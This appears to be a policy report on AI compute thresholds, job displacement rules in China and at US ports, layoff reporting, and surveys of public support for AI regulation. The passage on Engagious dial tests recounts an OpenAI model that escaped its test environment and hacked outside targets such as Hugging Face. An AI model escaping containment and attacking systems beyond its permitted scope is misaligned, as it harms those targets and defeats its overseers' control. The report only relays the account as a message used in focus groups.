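Van der Geest (2025), of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, argues in *Bigger Might Not Be Better* that compute thresholds draw attention away from simple systems that already affect people in areas such as employment, welfare and policing. The paper cites a fairly simple algorithm that a Dutch tax agency used to look for benefit fraud. The algorithm wrongly flagged many poor and minority families, some of whom faced unjust debts or were separated from their children. The harm came from how officials used the algorithm and had little to do with the algorithm's size.

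Narrow systems probably still cause most job losses from automation, and compute thresholds cover almost none of these systems.

Suppose that general models cause 10 of every 100 job losses from automation, and that half of those involve models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An American law with that threshold would cover the models behind five of the 100 losses, and would only require their developers to check for catastrophic risks.

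Supporters of compute thresholds never proposed them as a way to prevent these losses, so missing the losses does not mean the thresholds have failed at their purpose. Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds as a first filter to find models that might cause large-scale harm and deserve a closer look. They add that most rules in a complete system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defends thresholds as a way to catch dangerous abilities that models may soon develop, but concedes that they are poorly suited to present harms such as racial bias.

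Training compute has practical advantages as a legal trigger. Developers can estimate it in advance and calculate it cheaply, and regulators can check it against a data centre's records. A developer who reduces compute to avoid the law will usually end up with a weaker model. By contrast, nobody knows how many workers a model will replace until employers start using it.

Lowering the compute thresholds would be a bad way to cover job displacement. To include Google's 2016 translation engine, the EU would have to cut its threshold about 1,400-fold, to a level that 37 A100 chips can reach in a week. Even a threshold of zero would leave out a robot that follows a fixed program, because nobody trained it.

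A much lower threshold would also catch a lot of ordinary business software. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined a similar problem with limits on access to computing power. Common uses of AI, such as transcribing calls at a customer-service centre, needed more compute than any of the disinformation and fraud campaigns in the study, so a limit low enough to block the campaigns would also have disrupted legitimate businesses.

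If the duties applied to everyone who uses AI, they would cover a quarter of American business establishments. An annual outside audit is a small expense for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI, but it could cost a ten-person translation agency more than the software it uses.

This is a good argument against applying frontier duties to small systems, but a much weaker one against regulating displacement in other ways. A law could apply only to employers that replace more than, say, 100 workers, regardless of the technology they use, much as rules on mass-layoff notices already depend on the number of jobs lost. Such a law would cover a bank that closes branches but not a small translation agency.

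Appenzeller and Perault prefer a revenue threshold to a training compute threshold because revenue better separates large AI developers from startups. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and would benefit if those startups had fewer duties. Their proposal would still apply to companies that sell AI, so it would cover a large bank or carmaker that replaces workers only if legislators also regulated the use of AI.

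The number of businesses that use a model is a better guide to its effect on jobs than how powerful the model is. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models. The EU can already consider the number of users when it designates a model, but the designation would still have to be for systemic risk.

### Where thresholds can fail at their own task

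Thresholds could also fail to do what legislators intended, which is a more serious criticism than missing job losses. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from an AI policy newsletter, points out that compute is a cost companies already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to. The essay also says that a fixed threshold will eventually cover much of the AI industry, but that if regulators raise it as the frontier advances, smaller developers will soon reach today's dangerous abilities without any oversight.

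Puri, a researcher at RAND, offers evidence for the second half of this dilemma. In data on more than 5,000 open language models, the model size needed for a given average test score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated that consumer hardware could run nearly all of the campaigns examined, which involved disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. Puri assumes that small models are good enough to carry out these campaigns, and acknowledges that nobody has fully proved this.

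The FRONTIER Act is particularly exposed to this problem because regulators could raise its thresholds but never lower them. They would have to consider advances in algorithms when reviewing the thresholds, even though such advances are a reason to lower them. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold in either direction.

Supporters reasonably reply that the most dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so testing those models can reveal a danger before it spreads. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that oversight of the most advanced models can give people time to develop defences before smaller developers catch up. It also recommends a way to update the thresholds. Despite their criticisms, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's writers also conclude that training compute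 can help regulators choose which models to examine.

On balance, thresholds look useful for discovering new dangers and much less useful for controlling them once small models have the same abilities.

### Could frontier tests give early warning of job losses?

Oversight of frontier models could still help workers indirectly by showing which tasks cheap models are about to take over. The best models that run on a gaming computer are only about a year behind the frontier, so if a new frontier model can process insurance claims without help, a cheap one may be able to do so about a year later.

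None of the four laws requires developers to test for this. Regulators could add a fairly simple test, in which a model handles several hundred real customer-service cases or insurance claims. The developer would report how many the model completed correctly without help and how much each one cost to process. Regulators could repeat the test on small open models every few months to measure how quickly they catch up. A labour ministry would then have better evidence for deciding when to fund retraining or extend unemployment benefits.

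The FRONTIER Act would create some of the system needed for this. Very large developers would have to give licensed verifiers access to their records, systems and staff. But the verifiers would assess only catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department would have to restrict developers' confidential risk reports to officials with a specific need to see them. Congress would have to change the bill before labour officials could count on learning anything about jobs.

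Past cases suggest such a warning would sometimes help. GPT-3 came out in 2020, and companies used it to assist support staff several years before AI agents began to handle many cases alone. Tests of the early models could have given call-centre workers and governments a few years' notice. Freelance translators would have had almost no notice, because OpenAI released ChatGPT straight to the public and clients could use it the same day.

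Tests of frontier AI models would not have warned bank tellers of job losses, because phone banking reduced their numbers without any AI model learning to do a teller's job. Such tests would also miss job losses caused by a cheaper welding robot or a self-checkout machine.

A test can also show that a model can do a task, but not whether employers will use it. Exposure scores have the same weakness and have predicted job losses poorly. Results from real cases would be more informative, particularly if they included the cost of human checking, but officials would also need to follow hiring in the relevant occupations. Otherwise they might pay to retrain workers whose employers had no plans to replace them.

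## Rules on replacing workers: Chinese court rulings, port contracts and layoff reporting

Some rules apply when an employer replaces a worker with any machine or model, regardless of training compute. Chinese courts have ruled that adopting AI does not by itself entitle an employer to dismiss someone. Dockworkers on the US East Coast won limits on automation in their contract, and American legislators want employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

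### Two dismissals in China

A worker named Liu began collecting map data by hand for a Beijing technology company in 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to automated, AI-driven collection and closed Liu's department. It dismissed him late that year, relying on Article 40(3) of China's Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made it impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on new terms.

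Liu won at arbitration, which Chinese law requires before a labour dispute can go to court. The panel reasoned that the employer must have been unable to foresee or control such a change, as with a natural disaster or a new law that forces a factory to move. It considered adopting AI a business choice made to stay competitive, so the employer should bear the risk. The company also failed to show that it had tried to agree new terms with Liu. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), he claimed double the normal severance pay, and two courts upheld the decision in his favour.

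The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the better-known case, in which a Hangzhou worker named Zhou earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month checking the output of large language models. When the models took over this work, the company offered Zhou a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month. Zhou refused, and the company ended the contract and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation.

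Zhou sought more and won at arbitration, in a district court and on appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case in April 2026, held that replacing Zhou with AI was not a "major change", which usually means an event such as a relocation or merger. It also held that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had to pay over 260,000 yuan (about $38,000). This was presumably on top of its original offer, since Zhou had claimed additional compensation.

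Liu lost work to what was probably a narrow system and Zhou to general models, but the legal reasoning was the same.

### What Chinese employers may still do

The rulings do not ban employers from replacing people with AI. In a third case, a Guangzhou court ruled for a graphic designer named Wei, partly because the company had created a new design job and so still needed designers. But the judge, Chen Shiyuan, said AI could count as a "major change" if its takeover of a particular job became irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control, according to 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) ("Company cuts staff because AI replaced their jobs: a judge explains why this is illegal").

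Employers can also end a contract by mutual agreement, or use Article 41 of the same law, which allows collective redundancies after a major technological innovation. 新京报's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026) ("State Council responds to AI job replacement: what support can workers get?") notes that Article 41 requires a minimum number of redundancies, consultation with the union or staff, and a report to the labour authorities. The Hangzhou court advised employers to retrain workers first. If a company has to move them to other jobs, it should make a reasonable offer and cover extra commuting or housing costs, according to Chen and Qin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers*.

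An employer can also replace the worker and pay the compensation. Wei received about 35,000 yuan on top of about 33,000 in severance, which roughly doubled the payout. Zhou's award equals a little over ten months of the old salary. A company that expects AI to do the job cheaply for years could pay that much and still save money.

It is even easier for an employer to give a different reason for the dismissal. 虎嗅网's legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查* (2026) ("Reviewing AI's risks to employment") says that Zhou's employer first cited restructuring and admitted only at arbitration that AI could do the work. The commentary warns that the rulings may penalise honest employers but not those that cite poor performance or a reorganisation. It also describes a team in which AI lets three people do the work of ten. Because the job still exists, the other seven cannot easily show that AI replaced them.

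Enforcement is another weakness. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, says the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. Even workers who win may struggle to find similar work. Zhou won, but had not found a comparable job more than a year after losing the old one.

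China's government has asked employers to do more but has not required them to. In October 2026 the State Council's General Office published an opinion whose text appears in 中国政府网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026) ("State Council office: slow AI's displacement of workers"). The opinion tells officials to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to be careful about its pace in labour-intensive industries. It also encourages companies to give workers advance notice and help finding other work during an "unemployment buffer period", but it sets no length for that period and no penalties.

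### Cranes and gates on the US East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts, struck for three days in October 2024. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years. The two sides still had to settle automation by mid-January. The union wanted to ban automated gates, cranes and container trucks, according to California Insider's *Automation Could Make or Break New US Port Strike Agreement*. Its president, Harold Daggett, demanded "absolute, airtight language" against even semi-automation, the Journal of Commerce (2024) reported.

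The main obstacle was apparently a type of crane that runs on rails and stacks containers in the yard. These cranes make part of each movement automatically, so one worker in an office can run several at once, whereas a traditional crane needs at least one operator. Terminals in Virginia and New Jersey had used them since 2014, with the union's agreement.

The contract, which USMX has published, runs until September 2030. It gave the union only part of what it wanted.

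| Technology | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Banned |
| Remotely operated cranes that load and unload ships | Banned |
| Automation or AI that does clerks' work, such as checking containers in and out | Banned |
| Scanners, radio tags and appointment systems, which automated gates rely on | Employers must take them to a joint committee if they affect clerks' jobs |
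| Semi-automated yard cranes | Allowed, with one added job per crane |

Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports the added jobs, but also points out that a semi-automated yard will still employ fewer people than a traditional one. In New Jersey, the new workers will maintain the cranes instead of operating them. The contract defines "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a yard where one person watches several cranes doesn't qualify. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already has.

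For other new technology, an employer must notify the union before buying it and then negotiate staffing locally. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to arbitration. If an outside audit finds that a terminal has broken the rules, the terminal pays $10,000 a day into a fund for workers. These terms apply to both a simple scanner and a frontier model, because they depend on whose work the technology changes.

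### Who paid for the dockworkers' contract

Port employers and shipping companies initially pay for the contract. The top hourly wage will rise from $39 to $63, according to Fortune (2025). Dockworkers also receive "container royalties", a charge on each ton of cargo that the union first negotiated in 1960 to make up for jobs lost to shipping containers. Under the new contract, employers will no longer keep half of the royalties above a certain tonnage. The royalty has lasted for over 60 years and is a rare case of workers sharing in the gains from a technology that replaced many of them.

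Shipping companies can pass these costs on to importers and eventually to shoppers. Daggett valued the contract at about $35 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. Even if consumers paid all of it, each American household would pay less than $50 a year, and the limits on automation account for only part of that.

The larger cost to consumers could come from ports handling less cargo than they otherwise would. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) argues that East Coast ports have little room to expand, so they can grow only by stacking containers more densely. It cites a terminal that could handle 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume after installing modern cranes. But the contract allows such cranes, so the example counts more against the union's original demand than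 against the final deal.

Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported the union, arguing that the money automation saves is far less than the harm it does to workers. His argument is close to the economists' description of so-so automation, though he gave no figures.

On the West Coast, by comparison, the dockworkers' union has allowed employers to automate terminals since 2008 in return for better benefits, according to *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025) from the PMA, the employers' association. The ILA says automation in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated about 600 jobs. The shipping company Maersk responded with figures showing that the number of dockworkers there had grown, S&P Global reports. Neither side's figures isolate the effect of automation. Maersk's count includes anyone paid for at least one hour, so it could miss a fall in working time, and some of the added jobs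 could have come from growing trade rather than automation.

### Making employers report AI layoffs

The main federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they laid off because of AI and how many vacancies they left unfilled for the same reason. Layoff notices don't cover unfilled vacancies. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

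States have gone further. California has a new disclosure law, and New York asks about automation on its mass-layoff notices, though no company had cited AI on one by mid-2026. TechTarget's *Bans on AI layoffs* also describes a California bill, SB 951, that proposed 60 days' notice before "technological displacement".

The federal bill covers only AI, so a warehouse that replaces packers with conventional robots would have nothing to report under it, while one that buys robots with cameras trained to recognise parcels might have to report. California's law also covers other automated technology, so it avoids the question of whether a robot counts as AI.

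However broadly they are worded, all of these rules let the employer decide whether technology was the reason for a layoff, and officials can rarely prove otherwise. Facts that an auditor can check, such as staff numbers in each occupation, would be harder to manipulate.

### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies on AI and work into four types. "Brakes" slow automation to gain time. "Steers" influence the choices of employers and workers, for example by rewarding companies that keep staff. "Buffers" reduce the harm to people who lose work. "Shifts" change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth that AI produces.

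| Type | Example | Does it cover narrow systems too? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Chinese dismissal rulings | Yes |
| Brake | Dockworkers' contract | Yes |
| Brake | Illinois laws against replacing college teachers and therapists with AI | Only if they count as AI |
| Steer | New York bills to tax companies that replace workers, or deny them subsidies | Depends on the wording |
| Buffer | Unemployment insurance, a right to retraining | Yes, if any job loss qualifies |
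| Shift | Shorter working week | Yes |
| Shift | Public fund that owns shares in AI companies | Yes, if everyone receives the money |

Layoff reporting doesn't fit neatly into any of the four, because it provides information that the others need.

Buffers have a practical advantage over the other types. An unemployed bank teller needs the same help whether the cause was a phone app, a language model or a recession, and an unemployment office doesn't have to find out which. A rule that applies only to AI requires an official or court to decide whether AI caused the job loss, which researchers with payroll data have not been able to determine.

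### Anthropic's plan for displacement

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that ties the government's response mainly to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that retain workers when they adopt AI |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, rules that manage the pace of displacement |
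| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly funded by taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

Most of these are buffers and shifts. Wage insurance, for instance, temporarily tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic reports that the evidence on it is encouraging in the United States but less so in Canada and Germany. It acknowledges that retention credits can keep unproductive companies in business and attract fraud. At every level of unemployment, it wants AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to those customers' workforces.

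Rules to slow AI down would take effect only at about 10% unemployment. Anthropic says they would have to apply to all firms, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Anthropic sells the models that these rules would slow down, so it has an interest in a high unemployment threshold.

An unemployment trigger works for any technology, but serious job losses can fail to set it off. Robots eliminated an estimated 400,000 American jobs between 1993 and 2007. If everyone affected had become unemployed on the same day, the unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic recommends also watching wages and labour force participation, but the collapse of a single trade might not show up in those national figures either. A proposed tax on the tokens that AI models process would largely exempt robots and ordinary software.

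### Moving the work, or never hiring

Employers may respond to strict rules by moving work elsewhere. TechTarget argues that this is easier with office jobs than factory jobs, since a company can move a software team far more cheaply than a car plant. The Chinese rulings are too recent to test this prediction. Companies that already use outside contractors may not need to move anything, since cancelling a contract is not a dismissal.

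The rules also favour people who already have jobs. China's dismissal law does not protect graduates who have yet to be hired, and nearly one in six Chinese people aged 16 to 24 could not find work in June 2026. The law could even make it harder for them to find jobs, because employers may hire fewer people if dismissing them is expensive. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at a Chinese labour institute, told The Beijing News (新京报) that companies may already be adjusting to AI by freezing recruitment.

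Most workers threatened by general models cannot get contracts like the dockworkers'. According to Brookings, just under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the occupations most exposed to AI are among the least unionised. Dockworkers can also stop much of the country's trade by striking, whereas if freelance translators went on strike, their clients could use the software that was replacing them.

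## Survey evidence: does fear of job loss raise support for AI regulation?

Most workers have no union contract to protect them from automation, but they can vote, and politicians may offer rules on AI if enough voters want them. In surveys and experiments by political scientists, fear of job loss seems to increase demand for such rules, though modestly and not for everyone. It is much less clear that this fear also raises support for frontier safety regulation, because most of the surveys covered workplace rules or AI in general.

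### Warnings about jobs

Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, told some people how technology would affect routine, repetitive work and others how it would affect white-collar work. A placebo group received neither message. Heinrich and Witko expected both messages to raise support for regulation, especially when the message concerned a person's own type of work. The average response was modest, but among people who knew more about technology, the messages about AI strongly raised support for regulation.

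People who know how the technology works may find it easier to see what such news means for their own jobs. If so, the average response should grow as more people become familiar with AI. However, Heinrich and Witko assigned the messages at random but could not do the same with knowledge. People who know a lot about technology are probably more likely to have degrees and office jobs, and either could explain why they responded more. The experiment tests whether worry about jobs makes people want rules on AI, not whether they also want developers to check models for catastrophic risks.

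A more concrete warning may work better. In a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, workers watched a video of a language model doing the task they performed most often in their occupation. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

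Making the threat sound closer seems to have little effect. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang told three groups that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive, but gave them different timelines. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was far off, and they did not demand new policies.

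### From opinion to action

Battiston and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. About 3,300 of them read no political message. In that group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 61% expected the same of industrial robots, so people seem to worry about narrow and general systems about equally. They also knew little about either technology. Most overestimated the number of robots in their country, and only 24% picked the correct description of how a language model works from three options, fewer than random guessing would produce.

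Everyone else read a statement by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. The balanced version combined the two. The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with the group that read nothing.

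| Statement | Want politicians to intervene (64% without a statement) | Mention job losses when giving reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Warning people about jobs raised demand for government action, but most of the differences between the statements disappeared when respondents chose specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Just mentioning the subject may make people favour regulation, so a rise in support after a warning about jobs need not come from fear. Taxing robots was an exception, with clearly higher support among people who read the pessimistic statement than among those who read the optimistic one.

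Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people would sign a petition. About 43% of respondents said they intended to sign one of three on Change.org, but only around 3% did. Of those who signed, 36% chose the pessimistic petition, or about 1% of the whole sample. Signing took some effort, and 1% of a country's adults would still be a large number of people. None of the statements raised willingness to sign, and the optimistic and balanced ones lowered it by about 3 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue changes which policies people want but makes them less ready to campaign for those policies.

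### Using AI made people less worried about it

In another experiment, people used AI instead of reading about it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts and gave them three office tasks in July 2023: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated document. They encouraged 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

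Haslberger and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT felt no more likely to lose their jobs, though the researchers had expected its abilities to alarm them. The users were also 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some forms of it.

Yet their views on social policy moved left. They were more likely to want the government to provide training, and they placed themselves further left on an 11-point political scale. Support for job guarantees and unemployment benefits also appeared to rise, but those results were only borderline significant. The published version, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025), emphasizes the training result most. The questionnaire may partly explain the shift in political identity, since people who had just endorsed several left-wing policies may have felt they should call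 themselves left-wing.

Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might suffer and would need help. Because people can use a technology without worrying about it, this is compatible with the earlier finding from research on robots that people who worry about technology want governments to slow it down.

The result is discouraging for anyone hoping that contact with AI will build support for safety rules. The question about humanity comes close to the concern behind frontier safety regulation, and using ChatGPT reduced that concern. But the experiment dates from mid-2023, when ChatGPT could tidy up an email. Current agents can finish a day or more of skilled work without help, and an accountant who watches one close the month's books might come away with a different view of AI. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what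 people expect from government?* (2025) acknowledges that workers may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

### When voters accept job losses

People's views also depend on what a firm does with the money it saves. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, the United States and South Korea. Respondents considered different outcomes of using AI at work and said how strictly governments should regulate that use. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

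The least popular outcome resembles so-so automation, which replaces workers but barely raises productivity, although a firm's profit is not the same as its productivity. Voters, like economists, apparently dislike job losses that bring no benefit in return. They may therefore object more to a clumsy customer-service bot than to a frontier model that replaces the same number of people but makes the economy richer. A law that applies only above a certain amount of training compute would cover only the frontier model.

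Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the job outcomes changed opinions across the political spectrum. Supporters of the radical right reacted as strongly as anyone else.

The same survey found majority support in all 11 countries for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the United Kingdom. Such an authority would provide general oversight, so it could test frontier models or just as easily spend its time on privacy complaints and fake images. The survey's results on jobs show what people think about workplace rules, but they don't show that anyone supports the authority because of job losses.

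The article dates the survey to spring 2024 in its summary and to 2024 to 2025 in its main text. Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion* describes a presentation of preliminary results from ten countries in May 2024, so most of the interviews had probably taken place by then, with the eleventh country added later. Either way, respondents answered well before the debate in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about losing control of AI and the company's chief executive called for slower frontier development.

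### Safety over innovation, but whose safety?

More recent evidence comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, left control to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Varying the features at random lets researchers estimate how much each one affects people's choices.

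People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were each only about a quarter as large. China was the only country where the preference for safety was not statistically significant.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and found that people's preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. But in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies. This is some evidence against the idea that job fears lead to AI laws, since people seem least sure that governments should be in charge of AI in the workplace.

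"Safety" in these proposals covered risks ranging from unfair monitoring at work to weapons that escape human control. None of the three settings was about developing frontier models. Respondents first read about the benefits and risks of AI in each setting, so a preference for safety in the workplace might include a wish to keep one's job.

The survey also asked whether AI needs regulation at all. On average, people agreed strongly that it does, with no significant difference between occupations. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that worry about job displacement is widely shared across groups. It could also mean that people want AI regulated for reasons unrelated to their jobs. The results are consistent with both explanations, because broad occupational groups are a crude guide to who expects to lose work. People who expected AI to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly,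 but AI can affect people through hospitals or the police as well as through their employers.

Fear for one's job may also turn into distrust of politics in general. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the research. About 26% of workers mainly valued their job for its pay and benefits, while the others mainly valued a sense of purpose, the company of other people, or status. A fifth said they would stay in their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120% of their salary.

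Workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for more than money. This is only a correlation, and pessimists may expect the worst of both AI and politicians. Believing the system is rigged also doesn't mean wanting AI rules. These workers may doubt that any regulator would stand up to the industry, or may vote for whichever party promises to tear the system down. If Jacobs is right about what people value, cash payments alone would not satisfy many of those who lose their jobs.

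### Job losses against catastrophe

Campaigners for AI safety want to know whether to warn people about job losses or about catastrophe. *AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and about children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk, such as human extinction, did worst in every demographic group. Although the test shows which messages attract more interest, it doesn't show that people who respond to the message about jobs go on to support rules against catastrophe.

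Fear of an AI catastrophe doesn't seem to make people worry less about job losses. Neuroscience News describes a University of Zurich experiment in which some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. The headlines increased their fear of a catastrophe, but people were still more worried about present problems, including job losses and biased decisions. So a campaign about extinction need not distract voters from unemployment.

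Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to testing whether concern about jobs can lead to support for frontier safety rules. In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In July and August 2026 Engagious tested scripts on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The scripts began with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then raised the risk of catastrophe and proposed six policies. Several were clearly frontier safety regulation, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis.

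The researchers hoped that raising familiar complaints would give them the credibility to discuss stranger risks. This only partly worked in July. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, but conservatives were not convinced. In August the script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked targets including Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified and now found catastrophe plausible.

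The script that worked mentioned jobs, but the improvement between the two rounds came with the account of a real incident. Engagious did not test a version without the opening about jobs, so that opening may have helped a lot or not at all. Focus groups are also small, and people in them influence one another. Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. Some may have wanted to restrain AI companies for other reasons, such as job losses, and accepted safety tests as one way to do it.

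In a proper experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to read a story about job losses, a story about an escaped model, or neither. They would then ask separately about support for limits on layoffs, a general AI regulator, and safety tests for the most capable models. They should also vary whether the workers in the job-loss story were replaced by a robot, an ordinary app or a frontier model. If all three versions raised support for the safety tests equally, job losses from narrow automation could increase support for rules that don't cover narrow automation.

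Such an experiment might find only a small effect on support, because support is already high. Where 80% of people want an AI regulator, a warning about job losses can raise that figure by at most 20 points. The warning might have more effect on how much people care. 43% said they would sign a petition but only 3% did, which suggests that most supporters of AI regulation don't consider it urgent.

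### What parties do with this demand

Parties have so far offered little to workers worried about AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 speeches by searching for words related to AI and automation in many languages, then used a language model to identify those that connected the technology with work. The model and a person agreed on whether a speech belonged in the study for about 98% of the 538 speeches that both classified.

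Only 5,317 speeches did, or about one in 285. But the share of speeches about AI that mentioned its consequences for work rose from 18% in 2023 to nearly 34% in early 2026.

Chueri and Törnberg sorted the proposals in these speeches into four kinds. Enablement (investment, infrastructure and help for firms that adopt AI) made up 55.2% of mentions, regulation and restriction 21.8%, and training 20.6%. Compensation (such as unemployment benefits, shorter working hours or a basic income) made up 2.3%.

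| Party family | View of AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches that take a view, an opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Even split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches, a threat in about a third | Enablement |

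(The percentages can add up to more than 100 because one speech can describe both a threat and an opportunity.)

Robots appear to have moved exposed workers towards radical-right parties, yet these parties' politicians talk about AI much as conservatives do, in terms of competitiveness and national strength. Sacchi and Buzzelli found that radical-right voters care as much about AI's effect on jobs as other people do, so a rival party could try to win them over on the issue, or radical-right politicians could change their own position.

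Even the 21.8% figure overstates how often politicians propose to protect jobs. Of the proposals in that group, the largest share, 36.1%, concerned copyright and protection for the media and creative workers. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2% of the group, or about 6% of all proposals. Another 13% of the group were rules on how software manages and monitors staff, and the rest were regulations designed to leave room for innovation.

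The study can't show how often politicians link job losses to catastrophic risk, because it leaves out speeches about AI safety that don't mention work. But some politicians connect jobs with measures that would affect frontier developers. Chueri and Törnberg cite the US senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in a 2025 report that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. A few months later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres, which would slow the training of frontier models far more than the spread of narrow automation such as self-checkout.

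Parties may have good reasons to be cautious. One appears to be holding office, since governing parties talked more about opportunity and enablement than opposition parties with similar politics. Battiston and colleagues suggest another reason is that parties look for issues that divide voters and bring out supporters, whereas parties' statements about AI brought people's views closer together and made them less willing to sign a petition. The researchers also cite Borwein and colleagues, who found that candidates who promise to protect workers don't gain support over automation and AI the way they do over offshoring.

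## The 2026 US midterm elections: jobs, data centres and AI safety

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, after the first national campaign in which large numbers of candidates ran on AI. Tech Oversight, which campaigns for tighter rules on big technology companies, reports in *The AI Election* (2026) that Democrats and their allies ran two advertisements mentioning those companies from 2020 to 2024. It found advertisements about holding the industry to account in 136 races for Congress or governor in 2026.

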